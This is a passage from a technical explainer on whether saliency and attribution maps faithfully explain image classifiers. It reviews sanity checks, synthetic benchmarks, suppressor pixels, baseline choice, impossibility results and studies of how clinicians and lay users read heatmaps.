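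Training changes which parts of the picture appear in the map. Trained filters no longer point in all directions, so patches that activate none of them, such as those without edges, drop out. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the network VGG-16 layer by layer, leaving the later layers random. The background faded as they added trained convolutional layers, but adding trained weights to the final dense layers made almost no difference. The map therefore reflects what the convolutional layers respond to, but not how the network uses those responses to choose a class.

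They also changed a photo of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map barely did.

In the two-pixel network, unit c is off at (4, 3), so the score for class 2 is y2 = −0.5a + 0.1b = 0.2, and its gradient is (−0.4, 0.6). Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal to a and gives (0.1, 0.1). If we change the weight −0.5 to −0.05, y2 more than triples to 0.65 and the gradient becomes (0.05, 0.15), but the guided map is still (0.1, 0.1).

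### Why maps for different classes become the same

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several versions of LRP. The basic rule described earlier isn't affected, since in the usual ReLU networks it gives the same result as gradient times input. But its maps are noisy. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance back only along positive contributions.

Under the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in positive shares. Suppose one unit gives 70% to the first pixel and 30% to the second, while another gives 40% and 60%. Their maps are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which differ by 0.3 at each pixel. If a layer above uses the same shares, its first unit has the map 0.7 × (0.7, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.61, 0.39), and its second has (0.52, 0.48).

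The difference has shrunk to 0.09. Each further layer multiplies it by 0.3, so after ten layers it is about 0.000006, and every starting point leads to practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of non-negative matrices generally converge in this way to a rank-1 matrix, which sends every input in a single direction. Negative contributions can prevent this because they can push two maps apart again.

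They tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet pictures. For a photo with a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. More generally, the affected methods gave nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random class, with an SSIM close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference picture, was the only modified backward pass that didn't converge. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged too.

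A common compromise is to use the basic LRP rule for the dense layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. Randomizing weights in VGG-16 changed the maps made this way, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker, while the details within each area stayed much the same. Checking only whether the map changes would not reveal this.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule in the same way. Both methods discard negative terms, which brings the backward signal closer to the layer's activations and finally to the picture. Random weights don't disturb this process, but removing most of the weights does, and it changed the maps markedly in the paper's experiments. They argue that the maps show the information the network uses, not the importance of each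 pixel. The maps would then be useful for seeing which information passes through the convolutional layers, but not for explaining why the network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog".

### Are the test pictures too simple?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail the original tests because of the pictures used rather than a flaw in the method. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photos, which often have one centred object, could cause the same problem.

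They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture:

- **Cut digits.** The network has to detect whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** The pictures show a digit, sometimes with a rectangle or circle added. One network names the digit and another identifies the added shape.
- **Pairs of photos.** Each picture joins two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

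In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the paired photos, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photos. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

These results fit the theory of Nie and colleagues better than they might seem to. Guided maps depend on the convolutional layers, and a network trained to ignore baboons can learn to do so in those layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas the cat and dog maps came from different outputs of the same network. Guided backpropagation can pass a comparison between networks and still fail one between outputs. Yona and Greenfeld also judged a small number of maps by eye, so their study shows that the method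 can pass, but not how often it does.

### The dispute over similarity scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to invent LRP. Their first objection is that a map of random numbers is unrelated to any other map, so its SSIM is close to zero, which is the best possible score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

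Their second objection is that a correct map shouldn't always change completely when weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the later layers can make the lake matter, so it should stay blank on the map. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, many of the 1,000 class scores stayed close to their old values, and a faithful map should reflect this.

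They also compared the weight test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants found patches that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This ranking is nearly the opposite of the one from the weight test.

The objections are sound, but they don't explain the cat and dog maps, for which nobody had changed any weights. Good results on the occlusion test don't show that a map depends on the model. If a photo shows only a dog, covering the most detailed parts of the dog will lower the score for "dog", even if the map would be the same for every other class.

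Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their first version reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. As expected, this made gradient maps look more similar before and after randomisation, but it barely affected guided backpropagation and z⁺ maps. The gap between the best and worst methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

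Their second version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the pixel scores of each map into bins and measures how evenly they are spread, using the entropy ξ:

rise in complexity = (ξ after randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If random weights then spread the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy becomes 1.39, a rise of about 3.3 times the original value. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this measure. But the measure does not depend on where the pixels are. If random weights moved all the high scores from one corner to the opposite one, the rise would be zero, even though the map would highlight a different part of the image.

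Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three versions, where 1 is perfect. The original test was never the best in 16 comparisons, but the differences were often small, and no version scored above 0.74. The complexity version sometimes ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) or a version of LRP below a map of random numbers.

The maps from every method tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so all the methods pass the yes/no version of the test, but that version is easy to pass. A comparison between two classes in the same network is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't involve an artificial network and there is a clear reason for the maps to differ.

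### Recent results, including vision transformers

The choice of measure can also determine the result for a vision transformer. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own maps. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure by that measure, but their highest-scoring tenths overlapped by only 10.9%, about the level expected by chance.

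Both numbers can be right because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. Two maps of four patches, (11, 10, 10, 10) and (10, 11, 10, 10), have a cosine similarity of 0.998 even though they highlight different patches.

Other transformer maps have passed randomisation tests, usually run by the people who proposed the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between maps before and after randomisation for a transformer called HiT. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows that randomising attention layers destroys its maps for another transformer, DeiT-small.

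The results are hard to compare because the studies randomise different things. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) picks ten layers at random and uses 32 pictures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes its test as full randomisation, but for the transformer ViT-B/16 it keeps the trained weights that determine which patches exchange information. A map based on those weights could therefore stay similar even if it depends on the model.

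The problem with later layers also persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 to test a new method, related to LRP, that splits the network at a chosen layer. The maps changed less as the split moved deeper.

### Testing a map of a hidden unit

Most of these tests examine maps that explain class scores, but some evidence suggests that maps of hidden units have the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier finding that some backward-pass methods fail to discriminate between neurons. Nie and colleagues argue that guided maps for any two units in VGG-16's first dense layer are almost the same. Their evidence is that two randomly chosen units had similar distributions of incoming weights. This isn't conclusive, because weights with the same distribution can have opposite effects, as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do.

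Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In each layer of VGG16, they compared maps of the most active tenth of the units with maps of the least active tenth, leaving out units with zero activation. The two maps differed in early layers, but the difference vanished in higher ones. This result is expected if differences shrink with each layer, and it is a problem for rules that use late layers.

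*HINT* (2022) gives a more favourable assessment of guided backpropagation, which it uses to find the regions of a hidden layer that matter for recognising a bird. With fewer randomised layers, the regions focused more on the beak and tail, so the paper concludes that the method could pass the test when applied to hidden layers. This example shows that the regions depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish one unit from another.

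The studies above tested other things, but together they suggest two checks for a map meant to show what unit 12 responds to. The map should change when we randomise the unit's incoming weights, and it should differ from the map of another unit. Randomising the layers after unit 12 would be pointless, because a correct map doesn't depend on them.

Even a correct map won't pass these checks on every picture. In the two-pixel network, unit c has incoming weights of 0.5 from a and −0.2 from b. Suppose we replace them with 0.9 and 0.3 and use gradient times input:

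| Input | Map of c before | Map of c after | Share of x1 before | Share of x1 after | Share of x1 in the map of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (0.9, 0.7) | (3.6, 0.6) | 56% | 86% | 75% |
| (2, −3) | (1.0, 1.5) | (1.8, 2.7) | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At (3, −1), the map passes both checks. At (2, −3), b is off and all of c's activation comes from a. As a result, the new weights only make the map stronger, and the maps for a and c have the same pattern. The checks therefore need many pictures, including some on which the units behave differently.

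A bad method could also pass trivially. If the random weights turn the unit off, its gradient is zero and the map goes blank, which counts as a change. Using the weighted sum before the ReLU as the target avoids this. The second unit should come from a different channel at the same position in the image. Units at different positions receive input from different areas, so even an edge detector restricted to those areas would give them different maps.

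## When do the maps point to the wrong pixels?

A map can change with the network's weights and still highlight pixels that don't affect the prediction. This is hard to notice on an ordinary photo because nobody knows which pixels the network uses. Several groups have therefore built pictures and networks for which they know the relevant pixels, and compared the maps with those pixels.

### Networks with built-in reasoning

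Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, made 64-by-64-pixel pictures with up to three white objects in random places on a black background: a letter (A or B), a big box and a small box. They chose the labels so that a network had to follow a particular rule to predict them correctly. Two of their seven rules involve a single object, such as "answer 1 if the big box is present". The other five are more complex. One gives the answer 1 only if both boxes are present. Another depends on the big box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. To confirm that a trained network followed its rule, they tested it on new pictures that differed in only one object.

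They then measured what share of each map's total score fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as a success. For the two single-object rules, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and several other methods passed on average. SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did not, although the plain gradient does well when researchers randomise a network's weights.

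Every method did worse on the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only a version of LRP on the "both boxes" rule succeeded for every combination of objects. Adding irrelevant objects to a picture also drew attribution away from the relevant ones, even though the network's rule was the same. When photos of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, all the methods fell far short of one half in their worst cases, even for the single-object rules.

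In slides about the paper, Kim and colleagues show one picture with maps for four networks and ask whether any of them relies only on the letter. Two of them do for that picture, but the maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlight almost every object whichever rule the network follows, so a reader can't tell from them whether any does.

The scoring is a little too strict for the conditional rules. If the letter determines the answer because the small box is missing, the empty background matters too, so a map that assigns it some importance isn't clearly wrong. This reasoning doesn't justify maps that highlight a box the network ignores.

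Conditions with several clauses and late hidden units that combine several parts of an object are both complex rules of this kind, so we should expect their maps to highlight too much. One can check for this by removing the highlighted objects one at a time, then in pairs, and recording whether the condition still holds after each removal.

### Bird silhouettes with removable parts

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that measures the true importance of each part of a picture on the trained network itself. The pictures are black-and-white silhouettes of artificial birds, each with a beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. A ResNet-50 network was trained to tell 47 kinds apart. A part's true importance is the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. The training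 pictures included birds with missing parts, so removing a part did not create a kind of picture that was new to the network.

Two measures show how closely the maps match these true values. The first, similarity, adds up the overlap between the two distributions. If the beak's true share of the importance is 80% and the tail's is 20%, a map that gives each 50% scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The second, AUC, is roughly the chance that an important pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

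| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |

LIME fits a simple linear formula to the network's outputs on many partly covered copies of the picture, and RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the output it gives. LIME and KernelSHAP have a high AUC because they first divide the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background. Their low similarity means they still don't identify which parts of the bird matter.

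The similarity varies widely between pictures, which the averages don't show. For the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, its standard deviation is about 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.38. Many maps must therefore be almost entirely right and many others almost entirely wrong.

The same study also tests the methods on tables of three numbers, where the gradient scores 0.980 and integrated gradients score 0.642. The study defines a number's true importance as the change in output when that number falls by one hundredth of its range. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, whereas integrated gradients measure the number's effect over its whole distance from zero. A method's score therefore depends partly on whether it measures the kind of importance that the benchmark's designers chose.

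The designers' procedure also works for a hidden unit if the only change is to measure the drop in the unit's activation instead of the drop in the output. Anyone with pictures made of removable parts could use the procedure to test a mapping method before relying on that method for real photos.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can also tamper with a network so that a small pattern, called a trigger, makes it give a chosen wrong answer. They then know which pixels a good map should highlight. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* found that attribution methods often struggle to highlight those pixels.

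 The tests in this 2023 paper used 100 pictures, and occlusion was the only method that consistently did better than an edge detector.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is more positive. It reports that maps of tampered networks often show abnormal importance around the trigger, and it describes a classifier that learns from such maps to separate tampered networks from clean ones. The two findings are compatible because a statistical trace across many networks can be enough for a classifier, even if a person wouldn't find the trigger in a single map.

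A hidden unit may respond to a small pattern that its map mostly misses. To check for this, one can paste a small patch known to turn the unit on into an ordinary photo and see whether the map highlights the patch.

### Pixels that cancel noise

Some pixels get a high score even though they contain no information about the class. Suppose a camera photographs a small mark through haze, and the task is to tell whether the mark is bright (+1) or dark (−1). The first pixel shows the mark plus the haze, and the second shows only the haze.

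| Mark | Haze | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 | Unit a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright (+1) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | on |
| bright (+1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| dark (−1) | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | off |
| dark (−1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | off |

The second pixel, x2, is 3 or 0 for both kinds of mark, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The first pixel, x1, isn't enough either, because one dark mark has the value 2, which lies between the values of the two bright marks. Unit a in the two-pixel network computes ReLU(x1 − x2), which cancels the haze, so "a is on" identifies bright marks perfectly. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor.

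At (4, 3), gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give the map (4, −3) for unit a. Occlusion with zero gives (1, −3), because setting x1 to zero lowers a from 1 to 0, while setting x2 to zero raises it from 1 to 4. The pixel with no information about the mark has the largest score.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a version of this task with random noise. Whenever the noise in the two pixels is correlated, the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve this. For example, if the noise in x1 has three times the standard deviation of the noise in x2 and their correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor,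 x2, a weight 2.4 times as large as x1's.

Other methods give the suppressor a score of zero. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output across the dataset. For the four pictures above, with x1 − x2 as the output, the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

### Is a suppressor important?

One reply is that the network does use x2. Setting x2 to zero in the third picture, which shows a dark mark, raises x1 − x2 to 2 and turns on unit a. A map that left x2 blank would omit a pixel that can reverse the answer.

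The dispute is therefore about what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one statistically linked to what is being predicted, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) applies a similar requirement to image tasks in which the relevant shapes are known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish this from a feature's influence on the model, and their benchmark defines importance as influence. By that definition, the gradient is right about x2 and Pattern is wrong.

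When the question is which pixels make a hidden condition true, a map should be read as showing what influences the model. But people often read the highlighted pixels as evidence about the real-world outcome. A pathologist may take a highlighted patch of tissue for a sign of disease when the network only uses it to correct for the staining of the slide. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing such a suppressor can have no effect on the real-world outcome, so a person who acts on the map may change the wrong thing.

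In the haze example, someone looking at the map of unit a might call the unit a haze detector. Comparing pictures in which the condition holds with those in which it fails would prevent this mistake. The average of x2 is 1.5 in both groups, whereas the average of x1 is 2.5 when a is on and 0.5 when it is off. A pixel with a high score but the same average in both groups may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other pixels, which this comparison can't detect. In photos where objects move around, one has to compare parts of objects rather than fixed pixel positions.

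### A watermark that stands out

In a well-known success for attribution maps, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in those pictures than in pictures of cars, and researchers concluded that the map had exposed a shortcut in the network's reasoning. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even without such a shortcut.

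Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The first group of networks learned to rely on the watermark. AUC here is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Theirs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

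Clark and colleagues then drew maps with five methods and divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without one, however they had trained the network. Across all three groups of networks, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. When they compared only the networks for which the watermark was a clue with those for which it was evenly spread, the type of training explained at most 3%. The watermark's scores were highest in networks trained without watermarks.

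Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in a picture, largely regardless of the network. The evidence shows that a highlighted watermark isn't proof of a shortcut, but it doesn't settle whether the maps are wrong about the networks. A watermark may disturb a network that has never seen one, and the AUC of these networks did fall slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test pictures had the watermark. A network trained with evenly spread watermarks may subtract them, as unit a subtracts the haze. The ratio compares one area of the map with the rest of it, not with the watermark's effect on the output. It also ignores signs, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against "dog" look the same.

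The experiment covers one type of convolutional network, with each method at its default settings. A second study, on brightened and darkened photos of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for four of the five methods.

A logo or sharp edge that is bright in a hidden unit's map is weak evidence that the unit responds to it. A better test is to compare maps of the same photo with and without the logo and measure how much the unit's activation changes. If the logo is bright in the map but adding or removing it barely changes the activation, the unit may be cancelling the logo's effect, or the map may be wrong. Naming the unit after the logo would be a mistake in either case.

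### What a baseline can hide

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Yet the watermark now lowered the score of its area in all three groups of networks with two of the five methods, and in two groups with integrated gradients.

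Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value can make the score depend on how brightness is coded. Suppose 0 means black and 1 means white, and a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and a gradient of 2. Gradient times input gives it a score of 1.8. If the code is reversed so that 0 means white and 1 means black, the pixel's value becomes 0.1 and an equivalent network has a gradient of −2, so the score becomes −0.2. The picture and the network's answers stay the same.

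Integrated gradients can also give an important pixel no credit if it matches the baseline. For example, the unit u = ReLU(1 − x) detects dark pixels, where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a black pixel, u is 1. The pixel's score is 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey one and 1 with a white one. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in a set of small hand-built networks for testing attribution methods. Its example is a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative about a patient but may get no credit.

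No baseline is generally correct, and researchers are still studying how to choose one. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) compares fifteen methods, separating the effect of the baseline from the effect of the path between the baseline and the picture.

A map of a hidden unit may miss the pupil of an eye because the baseline is black. Drawing the map with black, white, grey and blurred baselines would reveal this. The condition has to be false on every baseline.

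### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they have attractive mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these properties prevent people from reliably using the scores to answer some simple questions.

The first property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the target's total change from its value at the baseline (or from its average value over several baselines). Integrated gradients were shown earlier to have this property. The second is linearity, which applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. In such a model, a pixel's score must be the same as if its own function were the whole model.

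The problem appears even with a single pixel. If the pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between or near those values.

| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | f rises |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | f falls |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
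| distance between x and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | f rises |

The first three models have the same score but respond differently to a change in the pixel. The fourth has a score of zero even though f is sensitive to the pixel. By linearity, the argument also applies to whole pictures, because each of these functions can be one term in a sum over many pixels.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of pixel values we are asking about, as a black picture usually does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with straight-line segments further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but purely linear models don't.

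Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a pixel raises the target. Let the sensitivity be the chance of detecting such an effect when it exists, and the specificity the chance of correctly reporting that it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves this, with one half for each. The theorem means that without further knowledge of the model, a user has no guarantee that a map from integrated gradients will do better than a coin toss, although some maps may.

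Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and the small photos of CIFAR-10, every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, and few people care about the effect of a single pixel. The result would be more worrying if it also held for whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't test them.

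Several questions remain answerable:

- The gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change.
- If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour.
- Completeness itself answers how far the target differs in total between the picture and the baseline.
- For larger changes, one can run the network on many altered pictures.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs the last approach needs. Suppose that the target changes at most L times as fast as the pixel, and that we want to detect an effect of at least ε when the pixel varies within a range δ. With n random values of the pixel, the test never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting the effect is at least

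1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. For ten pixels, the same precision takes roughly 20,000 runs, so a large region can be tested with only a limited set of changes, such as a few fills.

A hidden unit is the output of a smaller network, so the theorem applies to it if that network is flexible enough. It doesn't apply to the weighted sum of a first-layer unit, which is linear in the pixels. For deeper units, a positive score doesn't show that a brighter pixel would raise the activation, and a score of zero doesn't show that the pixel is irrelevant. One can test the effect of a particular change by making it and running the network up to that unit.

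### Deletion scores and unfamiliar pictures

Researchers often rate a map by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly the target falls, on the theory that a better map makes it fall faster. Others keep only the highlighted pixels. Like the earlier tests that remove or keep a region, both methods rely on the network's response to pictures unlike those it was trained on.

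Training does little to constrain how a network responds to pictures with deleted pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x1 and x2, are equal in every training picture. The units u = x1 and v = 6x1 − 5x2 then have identical activations throughout the training data. At (1, 1), both are 1. If we delete x2 by setting it to zero, u stays at 1 but v rises to 6. By this test, x2 is crucial to v and irrelevant to u, even though no training picture distinguishes the two units.

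Worthless maps can also get good deletion scores. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) examines a common score called Average Drop. It multiplies the picture by the map, so that pixels with low values in the map turn dark, and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. A map that is 0.5 at all but two pixels merely dims the picture, yet on 1,000 ImageNet photos it scored about as well as real attribution maps.

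They also built a dataset with known answers by placing six kinds of geometric shapes on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* books. Each background is equally likely to appear with any shape, so the backgrounds can't help the network tell the shapes apart. Of all the scores tested, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with how well a map matched the shape.

A score called ROAD did considerably better, and the trivial maps scored low on it. ROAD fills the deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, which looks less artificial than a black patch. It also deletes the same number of pixels twice, once starting from the highest-scored pixels and once from the lowest, and takes the difference in the network's confidence. If confidence is 0.30 after the first deletion and 0.85 after the second, the difference is 0.55. Damage that any deletion would cause affects both numbers and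 largely cancels out. ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't detect a map that ranks them correctly but exaggerates the differences between their scores.

The bird benchmark avoids the problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data. This works for a benchmark, but someone who retrains an existing network this way ends up explaining a different network.

Wilming and colleagues show that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so deletion scores also favor maps that highlight suppressors. A good deletion score is therefore evidence that the highlighted pixels influence the network, but not that they contain information about the class.

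When we delete pixels to test a map of a hidden unit, the unit may turn off because the picture has become strange. To help detect this, we can record the range of each activation in the layer on ordinary pictures. If unit v has always been between 0 and 1 and jumps to 6 after a deletion, the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on, and the result is weak evidence about real photos. A picture can be strange even when every activation stays within its usual range, so we still need the comparisons with other fills and random boxes.

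### Maps that change when the prediction doesn't

A deliberate alteration can change a map while the prediction stays the same. Maps can also be unstable without any tampering. In Lee and colleagues' example, ReLU(x − 100), raising x from 99.99 to 100.01 increases the output by only 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1.

When a hidden unit is barely on or barely off, a tiny change in brightness can make its map appear or vanish. Computing the map from the unit's weighted sum before the ReLU removes this sudden change at that unit, though units in earlier layers can still switch on or off. Redrawing the map for several slightly brightened, shifted or noisy copies of the photo shows which highlighted pixels keep their high scores. Pixels that lose their high scores are poor evidence for what turns the unit on.

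## Do the pictures help people judge a model?

People often test a map by looking at it and deciding what it shows, as Geng and colleagues did when they named VisionLogic's conditions. The result then depends partly on the viewer, and even an accurate map is of little use if people misread it. Researchers have studied this by giving people different pictures, or none, and comparing how well they do on the same task.

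### Doctors reading scans

Clinicians generally rate heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but the maps seem to improve their diagnostic accuracy only slightly. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their diagnoses were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction added 5.2 points and the map another 0.8. When the explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

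*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they may have done better partly because they had already seen the images. A highlighted tumour also shows that the model predicted one, so some of the gain may come from knowing the prediction.

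*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a study of experts, comes closer to isolating the effect of the maps. All the experts in the comparison could see which concepts the model had detected and could correct them. Those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without them. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

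Marks on a scan can also mislead readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that the AI had falsely marked "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the mark and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

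Experience doesn't always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Neither experiment used attribution maps, but a map usually comes with a prediction, so its viewers face the same temptation to agree with the prediction.

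Having software look for warning signs in the maps doesn't seem to work well either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that adding the maps to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people recruited online. In one task, participants saw a photo and the explanation for a single prediction, without the class names, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones.

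Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The five-point gap suggests that the maps hardly helped people recognise mistakes. But the study had no group without maps, since people who saw neither maps nor class names would have had no basis for their judgments. We can't tell whether the maps created the trust or people tend to believe any model.

In another task, participants saw four maps of the same photo, each for a different class, and tried to choose the one for the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For bird photos, participants chose the right map 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the photo correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not. For ImageNet photos, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

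The low score on the network's mistakes doesn't necessarily mean the maps are unfaithful. If a network misclassifies a tern as a gull, a faithful map shows what led to that prediction, which may be quite convincing. When participants had to choose the network's predicted class rather than the correct one, they succeeded on 53.6% of the network's mistakes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for having participants give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the activation values that prototype networks use. This criticism of the prototype studies is fair, but it matters less when participants choose between four heatmaps.

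### Predicting the model's answers

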